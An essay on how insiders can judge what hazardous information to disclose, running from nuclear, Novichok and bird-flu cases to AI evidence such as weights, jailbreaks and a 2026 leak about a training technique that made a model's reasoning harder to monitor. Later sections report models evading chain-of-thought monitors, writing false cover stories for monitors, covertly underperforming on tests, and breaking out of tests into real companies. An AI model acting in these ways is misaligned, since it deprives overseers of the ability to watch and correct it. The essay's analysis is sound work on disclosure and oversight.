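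One late deletion backfired. The army's first printing, of about 1,000 copies, included a sentence about an unforeseen problem that had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from working. Groves had considered this a borderline secret, and the Princeton University Press edition, published in September, left it out. Soviet translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition but included the missing sentence word for word. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who examined the translation in 1948, concluded that at least one Soviet expert had studied the report in great detail. Anyone who compared the two editions could see which sentence worried the Americans. Once the first edition was out, keeping the sentence would probably have been safer.

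It is hard to say how much the report helped the Soviet Union, which also had spies inside the Manhattan Project. Soviet publishers printed about 30,000 copies of the translation, and scientists consulted it when they ran into obstacles. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who worked on the French nuclear programme, called the report invaluable to any country starting atomic work, because it showed which approaches could succeed. He still thought the Americans had been wise to publish it, since total silence would have led to uncontrolled leaks. Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, called the report a serious breach of security.

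Goldschmidt's point exposes a weakness in the rules. Smyth and Tolman could check each fact separately and find it harmless, but a rival could still save years by learning from the whole account which routes to the bomb had worked. Bostrom calls a similar risk an idea hazard.

### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 Howard Morland, an anti-nuclear activist without a security clearance, set out to show that secrecy was not really protecting the design of the hydrogen bomb. He pieced together the basic design from published material, interviews and tours of weapons plants, and described it in an article for The Progressive, a small political magazine. He believed the aura of secrecy discouraged ordinary citizens from debating nuclear policy.

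A draft reached the Department of Energy, which asked the editors to remove the sensitive parts. They refused, and the government sued to stop publication. It relied on a law that makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone produces it, even if that person has never seen a classified document. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster, and in March he barred the magazine from printing it.

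The government's lawsuit revealed that Morland had got something important right. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, a government research centre, complained to a senator that officials had confirmed the central idea in court filings, and the government then classified the complaint. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons, described the design in a letter to another senator. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped the case the next day. The Progressive published Morland's article in November, and he later corrected a mistake in it.

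Morland had a fair point about secrecy, since an amateur had assembled the design in months. But the article could still have been harmful, because collecting scattered facts, discarding the wrong ones and explaining how the rest fit together is work that a weapons programme would otherwise have to do itself. Nobody has shown publicly that a country used the article to build a bomb, though a government that had done so would have no reason to admit it.

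Morland could have tried to make the same point with less risk by showing the article to weapons scientists and publishing only their opinion of it. But a scientist with a clearance who confirmed the design would have been illegally disclosing a secret. No authoritative reader was free to vouch for him, so he published the design itself. Nondisclosure agreements that prevent a company's staff from confirming anything could similarly push an AI insider towards publishing hazardous details.

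### Vanunu's photographs

Vanunu did find expert readers. He worked for about nine years as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona and secretly took nearly 60 photographs there before leaving in 1985. Israel would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons. Vanunu opposed them and thought Israelis, who had never had a chance to vote on the programme, should know about it. In 1986 he told his story to Peter Hounam, a reporter for the Sunday Times in London.

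The paper had particular reason to be careful, because three years earlier it had fallen for forged diaries attributed to Adolf Hitler. It had Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, question Vanunu over two days. It also showed the photographs and a transcript of Vanunu's testimony to Theodore Taylor, a former designer of American nuclear weapons. Both found the evidence convincing, and Taylor concluded that the Israeli programme was considerably more advanced than any earlier report had suggested.

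The Sunday Times published the story on 5 October 1986. Its main claim was that Israel had produced enough material for 100 to 200 weapons, when most outside estimates had been much lower. To support this, the paper printed some of the photographs and a drawing of the underground plant, so readers did learn something about how Israel had organised its production. But to use that knowledge they would have needed their own reactor and industrial plant, which very few could have built. Readers didn't need a bomb design to judge whether Israel had a large arsenal, which was the question that mattered to the public.

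Barnaby and Taylor could judge whether the equipment in the photographs was what Vanunu said it was, and whether he understood the work he described. But they could not count the weapons, so the estimate of the arsenal's size relied on production rates that Vanunu remembered. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has more recently put the arsenal at about 90 warheads. Expert readers had more reason to be confident of the programme's existence than of its size, and an evaluator reading an AI company's files would also need to assess these two kinds of claim separately.

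The checking also took weeks, during which Vanunu was in danger. A rival paper, the Sunday Mirror, printed his picture in an article that ridiculed his claims. On 30 September, five days before the Sunday Times published, an Israeli agent calling herself Cindy persuaded him to go with her to Rome, where other agents drugged him and took him to Israel. A court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years in prison, of which he spent more than 11 in solitary confinement. Israel still did not acknowledge having the weapons, but as in Morland's case, the official reaction made the story more believable, because Israel probably would not have kidnapped him if his claims had been false.

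### Mirzayanov's first disclosure

Mirzayanov was a chemist at the Soviet institute that developed chemical weapons, and his job included protecting its secrets from Western spies. He took samples outside its facilities to check whether foreign agents could detect the work. According to *A book review* (Porteous, 2010), these samples showed him that people nearby were breathing toxic chemicals at levels far above permitted limits. He says he spoke out mainly because of the danger to their health and the environment. The institute had been developing a new class of nerve agents, known as Novichok, while Soviet leaders denied having such a programme.

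Vil Mirzayanov first raised his concerns inside the institute, which rebuffed him. In 1991 he hinted at the programme in a short newspaper article, which few people noticed apart from the KGB and his employer, which fired him. He tried again in September 1992 with an article in Moscow News and an interview with the Baltimore Sun. *NYT Holiday Books Edition Features Author Vil S. Mirzayanov’s ‘State Secrets’* (2014), a post on his own blog, says that he gave no formulas and no instructions for making the agents. The authorities arrested him in October, held him for 11 days and then kept him under house arrest until his trial.

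Outside chemists could not test what Mirzayanov had said in 1992, because he had published nothing they could check. But his prosecutors had to treat the information as a genuine state secret, and he pointed out that by accusing him they were in effect admitting that the agents existed. With the help of a determined lawyer and growing support abroad, he eventually won his freedom. Porteous adds that the government had based its case on a secret decree issued after the event, although the Russian constitution prohibited prosecutions on that basis.

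The disclosure also reached officials who could act on it. Zanders, a chemical weapons specialist, writes in *Novichok between opinion and fact* that a US Senate report of September 1994 cited dissident scientists' accusations as grounds for suspecting that Russia was trying to keep an offensive capability. He also quotes Jonathan Tucker's history, which says that Russian officials admitted researching the new agents but argued that they only had to declare stockpiled weapons. Mirzayanov had drawn this admission without publishing any of the agents' chemical structures.

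### Why Mirzayanov published the structures

Mirzayanov wanted more than an admission. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1993, bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. It also lists chemicals that countries must declare and let inspectors check, but Novichok agents were not on those lists. Zanders explains that the Novichok programme became known only after negotiators had finished the treaty, and that Russia afterwards declined to supply formal data.

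Mirzayanov (2009) wrote that he had supported American ratification of the treaty hoping that governments would add the agents later, and had then waited "14 long years in vain". He wondered whether Russia and the United States had secretly agreed to keep quiet. He therefore included the agents' structures in his memoir, *State Secrets*, which he published himself in 2008. He told The Daily Beast, in *Sorry I Developed the Weapon That Poisoned a Russian Spy*, that people from the US intelligence community had urged him to leave the structures out because they feared the knowledge would spread. He replied that they could take him to court, and that "Russian secrets are not American secrets".

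He also argued that terrorists could not use the information, since making such weapons had killed or maimed some of his own colleagues, who had proper equipment and training. Porteous accepts this about terrorists but asks about governments, which may have laboratories and be willing to sacrifice their workers. She also doubts that officials left the agents unlisted out of ignorance. They may have decided that inspections would cost too much for what they achieved, since some ingredients have civilian uses. Tucker suggested that the United States and Britain avoided listing the agents because the list itself would show others what to make.

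If Tucker was right, Mirzayanov was trying to force governments to act by publishing what they were trying to keep from spreading. A 2009 US State Department cable, later published by WikiLeaks, supports this reading. In it, the department told American diplomats to avoid "any substantive discussion" of Mirzayanov's book at a meeting on export controls. The department may have been trying not to draw attention to the structures, but its silence made it harder to confirm that he was right.

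The book changed very little for ten years. In a paper for a 2013 review of the treaty, the OPCW, which oversees it, reported that its scientific advisers had too little information to comment on whether Novichok agents existed. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) reports that publications disagreed about the structures and that the advisers had no independent way to tell which were right. Mirzayanov had released the most dangerous part of his evidence, but the people he most needed to persuade still could not verify it. Test data given confidentially to the OPCW's laboratories would have helped them more than a formula in a memoir.

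Governments finally acted because someone used the weapon. In March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. A woman died after a second incident nearby in June involving the same chemical. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. In October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of such agents to the treaty's most restrictive list, and Russia made its own proposals. Kelle describes a year of objections and revisions before the member states adopted both sets together in November 2019.

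The additions took effect in June 2020 and were the first change to the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*. SIPRI explains that they brought the agents under the treaty's rules on declarations and verification. The OPCW also added data on the agents to the database its laboratories use to identify chemicals.

Mirzayanov told Daily Sabah (2018) that the Salisbury attack might not have happened if governments had controlled the agents earlier. This is possible but doubtful, because the treaty already banned using them, and a government prepared to break that ban might also have hidden its stocks from inspectors. When someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020, two months after the lists changed, OPCW laboratories found a related agent that the lists still did not cover.

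To hold the Russian government to account, Mirzayanov published a method for making a nerve agent in his book. There is no public evidence that anyone used it to make one, though he accepted that it was possible. But the book helped Russian officials deflect blame after the Salisbury poisoning. They argued that the formulas had been public for years and that other countries could have made the poison.

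### The bird flu papers

In the bird flu dispute of 2011 and 2012, the people who wanted to withhold a method also wanted to share it with those who needed it, but they had no system for doing so. Separate teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered bird flu viruses to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might behave in people. The H5N1 virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but did not spread easily from person to person, and both teams wanted to learn whether it could start a pandemic. Fouchier submitted his team's results to the journal Science, and Kawaoka submitted his team's to Nature.

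The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions but removing the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also wanted the government to find a way to give the full papers to people with a legitimate need for them, such as health officials watching for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The journals were willing to consider this if the government could make such an arrangement work.

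The plan raised practical questions that nobody had settled in advance. Someone would have to hold the full text, decide which scientists in which countries could see it, and stop them from passing it on. American freedom of information and export control rules added legal problems. Countries such as Indonesia had supplied virus samples to the world's flu laboratories and could reasonably object if foreigners then kept the results from them. In February 2012, flu experts and officials meeting at the World Health Organization concluded that it would be better to publish the full papers after a delay than to publish redacted ones.

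The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions, and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's. One reason was that there was no workable system for restricted sharing. The board had also received new information, including Fouchier's clarification that his altered virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. Michael Osterholm, a board member who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May and Science published Fouchier's in June.

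The board's reversal is therefore weak evidence on whether the details were safe to publish. Some members changed their minds about the danger, but they were also choosing between full publication and a redacted version that health officials could not have used properly. The redaction had also come too late to keep the idea secret. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and by December newspapers around the world were reporting that scientists had made bird flu spread through the air. Any capable laboratory now knew it could be done, whichever version the journals printed.

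## Which facts about an AI system help others to build or misuse it?

The bird flu panel had to judge who could repeat an experiment, how much work a published method would save them, and whether anyone could limit the damage afterwards. An AI insider can ask the same questions about each piece of evidence.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe propose judging whether publishing a dangerous finding would help people who want to misuse it more than people who want to defend against it. Attackers gain little if they would have learned the finding anyway, or if they lack the skill and resources to apply it. Defenders gain a lot if a fix exists and they can distribute it easily. Publishing software flaws often helps defenders more, because a company can write one patch and send it to millions of computers. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers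 against simply borrowing disclosure rules from software security, since many misuses of AI work by fooling people, which a patch can't fix.

The table applies this reasoning to the main kinds of AI evidence. The ratings are rough judgements about typical cases.

| Evidence | Who could use it | What it would save them | Can anyone undo a release? | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone who can rent powerful enough computers | Nearly the whole cost of training | No | Very high |
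| Code | Other developers, and attackers if it covers security | Up to months of engineering | In part, by changing passwords and settings | High |
| Training techniques | Developers with chips and skilled staff | Anything from nothing to years | No | Low to very high |
| Ways past safeguards | Anyone with an account | Hours or weeks of trial and error | Often, once the developer blocks them | High until blocked |
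| Dangerous outputs | Anyone able to follow them | The work of getting a model to produce them | No | Low to very high |
| Unpatched flaws | Skilled attackers | The search for the flaw | Mostly, once users install a fix | High until fixed |
| Evaluation scores | Few people | A little time choosing a model | No, but they do little harm | Low |
| The fact that something is possible | Well-funded developers | Doubt and false starts | No | Usually low |
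| Emails and policies | Almost nobody | Almost nothing | No, but they do little harm | Very low |

### Weights and code

Weights rank highest because they are the finished model. Running a large model requires expensive chips, but renting them costs far less than training the model did. Anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals that the developer trained in. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) describes doing this to one of Meta's models for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities intact. The developer also can't recall copies of the weights. Meta gave the weights of an earlier model, LLaMA, to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online.

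Code varies more in how much it would help others. The programs that train a model show how a company solved hundreds of engineering problems, which would help a rival that has its own chips. The program that monitors a model could show an attacker what the monitor overlooks. But an insider may need to disclose only one line of a settings file and its date to support a claim that the company switched a monitor off.

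### Workarounds, outputs and flaws

More people could use a method of bypassing a model's safeguards than any other item in the table. The developer can usually block the method after learning of it, so the danger is temporary. This isn't true of open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the developer cannot update the downloaded copies. A method that works on one company's model may also work on another's.

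Developers train new models on public text, so a detailed account of how monitoring fails can end up in a future model's training data. Much of this monitoring relies on the chain of thought, the notes that a reasoning model writes to itself as it works on a problem. OpenAI found that when its model GPT-6 Astra was told that a monitor was reading these notes, it shortened them disproportionately while doing something it shouldn't. The LessWrong essay *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that later models will probably assume from their training data that somebody is always reading their notes. The essay does not spell out how a model might hide a code in its notes, on the ground that the answer would be an information hazard.

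The danger of publishing a model's output depends more on its subject than on the fact that a model wrote it. A working procedure for making a pathogen is as hazardous in a leaked transcript as in a textbook. Readers of the transcript can see it without getting past the model's safeguards, and patching the model afterwards won't help. A clumsy phishing email from the same model could do so little harm that it barely needs redacting.

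An unpatched flaw is like a workaround, except that the people who must install the fix may be slow to do so. If the flaw is in an AI company's own security and could let a thief get to the weights, it should have the same rating as the weights.

### Scores and the fact that something is possible

Test scores can reveal a lot about a danger without showing anyone how to build or misuse the system. OpenAI tested whether its models could follow instructions about how to write their chain of thought, an ability that might help a model disguise its reasoning. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Those figures alarmed researchers but would not help anybody build or attack a model. At most, a would-be attacker could use a high score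 on a dangerous task to choose which model to try first.

Publishing test questions can spoil the test. The UK AI Security Institute measured how well Astra solves mathematics problems without writing any notes, and cautioned that contamination (the presence of the problems, or similar ones, in the training data) might have inflated the result. An insider who publishes the questions along with the score makes contamination more likely for the next model.

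Knowing that something works can keep a well-funded developer from abandoning the right approach too early, as Goldschmidt said of the Smyth Report. AI companies themselves reveal much of this information by advertising what their products can do. It helps rivals more when it concerns an unreleased model or shows which of many published ideas turned out to be worth the money.

### Why emails and policies are usually safe

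An email can show that a manager read a warning about a model and released the model anyway, without helping a stranger train or attack an AI system. Emails, minutes and policies are also easier to redact than a technical report. If an email contains a password, code or a paragraph on method, an editor can remove it and keep the part that records the decision.

Company plans and policies are usually low-hazard, but there are exceptions. A research plan may show which approaches the company tried and dropped, which could save a competitor months. A monitoring policy that lists exactly what staff review also reveals what they don't. Attachments need as much attention as the message itself. Companies may still fight hardest over the release of this low-hazard material because it is the most embarrassing.

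### The report on OpenAI's Astra

Training techniques are the hardest kind of evidence to rate, as a leak about OpenAI's Astra model shows. On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released the model, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* named a technique that had improved Astra's performance and said it would make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. The source was an unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development.

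The technique is called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. Roughly, the model processes the same text several times before writing anything. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that such a model can do more of its thinking "in its head" and has less need to write notes. Researchers fear that this could eventually lead to "neuralese", reasoning that people cannot read at all. Companies are drawn to the technique because it can get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model.

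The Information's report said that the loss of visible reasoning was not necessarily a significant problem in Astra, and that OpenAI was limiting its use of the technique. The larger worry, inside OpenAI and elsewhere, was that other developers might "adopt and supercharge" it. The article then named the technique and mentioned a published paper describing something similar.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied about four hours later that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He wrote that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. Depth here means roughly how much thinking a model can do before it has to write something down. Hashim noted that Pachocki did not deny using the technique. OpenAI disputed the report and told Mills that it had not intended Astra to write out less of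 its reasoning (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

### Did the public need to know?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He had just helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. He thought OpenAI or others might expand the technique until a model did almost all its reasoning out of sight, which would have ruined an investigation like his.

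In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) pointed out that OpenAI itself had said better monitoring might have prevented the break-in. He called the chain of thought a "slender thread" and thought it dangerous to sacrifice it for what might be a small gain in performance. In *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control*, Lovely (2026) argued that avoiding tempting but dangerous training techniques was one of the few areas where the industry's voluntary restraint had largely worked, and that OpenAI had now broken the biggest taboo.

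Marcus and Lovely were criticising OpenAI, and neither discussed whether The Information should have named the technique. But if restraint depends on an unwritten rule, outsiders can enforce it only when they learn that someone has broken it. OpenAI had also, in a sense, endorsed this rule. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper recommending that developers measure and report how well people can monitor their models.

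Naming the technique also had some value to readers, because researchers could estimate how bad it was and correct the report more easily than a vaguer one about "opaque reasoning". One researcher, who posts as xuan, replied that looped transformers had been around for years, that they do not eliminate the chain of thought, and that their effect would probably be similar to adding more layers to a model.

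However, the public didn't need the name to learn that monitoring had got worse. OpenAI published that two days later in Astra's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. OpenAI reported the figures on controlling the chain of thought and conceded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model covertly tried to underperform on a test. The leak may have made OpenAI more forthcoming, but two days is little time to run such tests.

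It is also uncertain whether the technique caused the decline. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, attributed it to a jump in intelligence rather than changes in the model's design. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka also thinks that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and so needs fewer notes. *Astra is hard to monitor* questions whether this explains everything, because the drop was larger than earlier trends would predict. If OpenAI is right, The Information exposed a technique that had little to do with the danger.

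### Did naming it invite copying?

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny being the source of the leak and say that the article "undermined our own work on cross-company limits" on designs that people cannot monitor. Their complaint is plausible, since two of them were lead authors on the 2025 paper and Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to such limits, though they also had reason to distance themselves from a leak while rumours about their dismissal were circulating.

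They do not explain how the article did the damage. The article could have taught competitors something useful, or convinced them that OpenAI had already abandoned the restraint it was asking of them. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, worried about the second possibility and wrote that a race started by a false belief about OpenAI's models would be "incredibly stupid". Several experts interviewed for *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) were less troubled by Astra than by the precedent, which they expected other companies to follow and extend.

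The article taught readers little new about method. Raschka traces the basic idea to a paper from 2018. Later researchers published several variants, and by July 2026 anyone could download at least one small model built this way, Nanbeige4.2-3B. Raschka also describes research from September 2026 that estimated a looped design needs about 7% to 18% less computation in training to reach the same result. That saving is useful but would not turn a minor company into a leading one. He suspects that better data and training matter more to Astra's success.

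Rivals could not have learned from the literature that a leading company had found the technique worth using in its best model. Revealing this is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because hundreds of published ideas never prove useful at scale and the article identified one that apparently had. Lovely wrote that OpenAI had created a "ladder of capabilities that anyone can climb", which suggests why the disclosure might matter.

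Other developers used the technique afterwards. The Chinese company Zhipu released its GLM-5.4 model on 23 November. An article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (2026), describes the model as a looped transformer and presents Astra as the start of the excitement about looping. In December an engineer, Titus, reported adding loops to Qwen 4, a Chinese open-weight model, in *Qwen 4 Is Looped!* (2026). General accuracy hardly changed, at 82.6% against 82.0%, but the altered model needed only half as many thinking tokens on some planning and bug-fixing tasks. Academic work also continued, with Ma's *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) proposing ways to make such models cheaper to train and run.

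These dates don't show that anybody copied OpenAI because of the leak. Zhipu released its flagship model less than twelve weeks after the article, which is a short time to design, train and test one, so it may well have started earlier. Ma's paper continued earlier work, and The Information's *New Reasoning Strategies Sweep Through OpenAI, Other Developers* already described a wider trend in early September.

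On this evidence, the technique belongs near the bottom of its range in the table. The leak probably gave competitors a useful hint but no new method. The damage to trust between companies may have been more serious. Leaving out the technique's name would not have prevented that damage, because a report that OpenAI had secretly adopted a less readable design would have caused the same suspicion. If an unpublished technique had a large effect, however, its name alone might be enough for a skilled team to work out the rest.

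It was also possible to describe the danger without describing the design. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 changed some critics' minds within hours. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the original report "very bad if true" and called the clarification "great news". Redwood Research, a safety research group, wants companies to report regularly, with outside verification, how far their designs allow hidden reasoning. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a way to measure this. An insider who disclosed that measurement would give the public something close to what it needs to judge the risk, although readers would still have to trust the figure.

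### An early test: GPT-2

OpenAI had made its own claim about hazardous information seven years earlier. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a paper about the model and a much smaller version. It then released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

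OpenAI withheld the weights of its largest GPT-2 model but published the method, which kept two graduate students from matching the model for only about six months. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their own model of the same size, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They got most of the information they needed from OpenAI's paper.

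When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. That was weak evidence on its own, since few people had been able to use the full version and successful misuse can be hard to spot. But anyone could download it from then on, and no major disinformation campaign is publicly known to have relied on it. OpenAI seems to have overestimated the danger of GPT-2, though people later used better models for spam and propaganda.

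OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model did little harm, and outside researchers used the time to study how convincing the model's text was and how to detect it. The main harm was to OpenAI's credibility, because critics accused the company of exaggerating the danger for publicity. An insider who calls every technical detail too dangerous to publish risks being accused of exaggeration too.

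### How long does withholding help today?

One way to estimate this is to ask how soon a capability that only closed models have will appear in a model that anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. He calculated that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity alone, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

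Keeping a fact about a current public model secret therefore delays wide access to the model's capabilities by perhaps three to seven months, and often by less, because rivals have many other ways to catch up. The true gap between public models and open-weight ones could be longer if open-weight developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks. The gap is certainly longer for unreleased models that companies use internally, so evidence about those needs more care.

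Some details become much less hazardous if an insider waits a few months to publish them, because the developer can block a workaround or fix a security flaw in that time. A new training technique will probably lose most of its value to competitors within a year or so, as others find it or something better. But a procedure for making a pathogen stays just as dangerous, so there is no date after which an insider can safely publish it.

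The short gap also makes an early warning more valuable. If a closed model can already give real help with a biological weapon, an open-weight model with no effective safeguards may be able to do so within a year. Health officials and governments would need to know as soon as possible. They could start preparing based on a verified test result, without anyone publishing the model's answers.

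## What have AI insiders disclosed so far, and what did they leave out?

The best-known AI insiders have not given the public a test result of that kind. They have mostly offered forecasts, descriptions of their colleagues' beliefs, and complaints about how companies treat staff who raise concerns. Apart from the unnamed source who told The Information about Astra's training technique, none seems to have released anything that would help a stranger build or misuse a model. But they also left out details that could hardly have hurt anyone, which made their warnings easier to dismiss.

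### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. They wrote that AI companies know much more than the public about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak obligations to share this information with governments. They argued that broad confidentiality agreements prevented staff from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to act on them.

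The signatories gave no example of a danger that a company had hidden. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to allow open criticism as long as it protects trade secrets, and to set up an anonymous way to contact the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

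They qualified this last request by accepting that people who report concerns "should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily". They said staff should first try a company's anonymous channel if it had an adequate one, and should otherwise remain free to go to the public.

An insider can use this clause to decide in what order to approach recipients, but it is little help in deciding what to disclose, because it does not distinguish hazardous information from information that is merely confidential.

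The best evidence for their complaint was already public. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, and published some of the documents. Within about a week OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it. The documents embarrassed OpenAI but contained nothing anyone could use to cause harm.

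OpenAI replied to the letter itself in more general terms, saying it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline. Lawmakers later considered legal protection for AI whistleblowers, but the letter was only one of several influences on them.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In his seven posts of 8 September 2026, Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes, he said, but were "locked in a race to get there first". He also wrote that senior people used sensible-sounding language with the press but admitted their fear in private. In an interview with Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*,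 he described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pressing on.

Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a huge body of text, for three years, but had spent only the last four months at Anthropic. He therefore probably knew more about training techniques, which he sensibly did not describe, than about how either company made its safety decisions. He had reported seeing no compromise of safety at Anthropic, so his account may contain no incidents because he knew of none rather than because he withheld them.

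Several colleagues backed him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

These replies are good evidence that people at Anthropic hold such fears, but much weaker evidence that the fears are correct. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) calls Hubinger's figure "a belief, not a measurement". The belief was not unusual. Nolan points out that in a 2022 survey, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Marks did mention incidents that outsiders could check,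 in which models from several developers hacked their way out of tests and into real companies, but the companies had already disclosed those incidents.

Two Axios editors wrote in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that the "vague warnings are impossible to validate or appraise", but that it would be reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models. A senior Democrat on a congressional committee told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility.

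Anthropic's official statement, as paddo quotes it, referred to "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further on 12 September, when he published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree". Coxon called the essay "a substantial step" in an interview reported in ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026). But they disagreed about the remedy, because Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that slowing down did not mean halting training.

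Solender reports that within three days of the posts, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had also called for urgent action. One proposed a special committee on AI, and another promoted a bill requiring developers to build in a "kill switch". The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same bill. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that he was due to testify in October to New York City Council, which was considering its own AI bills.

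Much of this was attention for existing ideas. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI, but paddo says he was already drafting it. Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent, and the House had only four more working days before the November election. President Donald Trump largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering (Hallas, *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, 2026) and called the appeals for a slowdown a "hoax" (The New Voice of Ukraine, *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*, 2026).

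Coxon's influence is also hard to separate from that of other events at the time. OpenAI's leaders had issued warnings a few days before he resigned. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the same month. Amodei may already have been planning his essay.

### Two dozen anonymous sources

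Many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The article, which Axios published on 24 November, relied on more than two dozen sources. They said both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the internal models were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in tests. Some models hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use or to stop training new ones.

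The article draws on two dozen sources, so it is unlikely to reflect one employee's grudge or misunderstanding. But Mills describes them as familiar with the internal debates, and some worked outside the two companies. Several may have been describing the same meeting or repeating the same rumour. Readers can't tell how many had seen a failed test themselves, so there may be far fewer than two dozen independent observations.

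The article gives two general explanations for the danger. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests, can teach it to cheat, and more capable models show less of their reasoning. Researchers had discussed both problems in public for years, so describing them would not give a rival developer a useful method. Mills mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and the attack on Hugging Face as public signs of what unreleased models can do.

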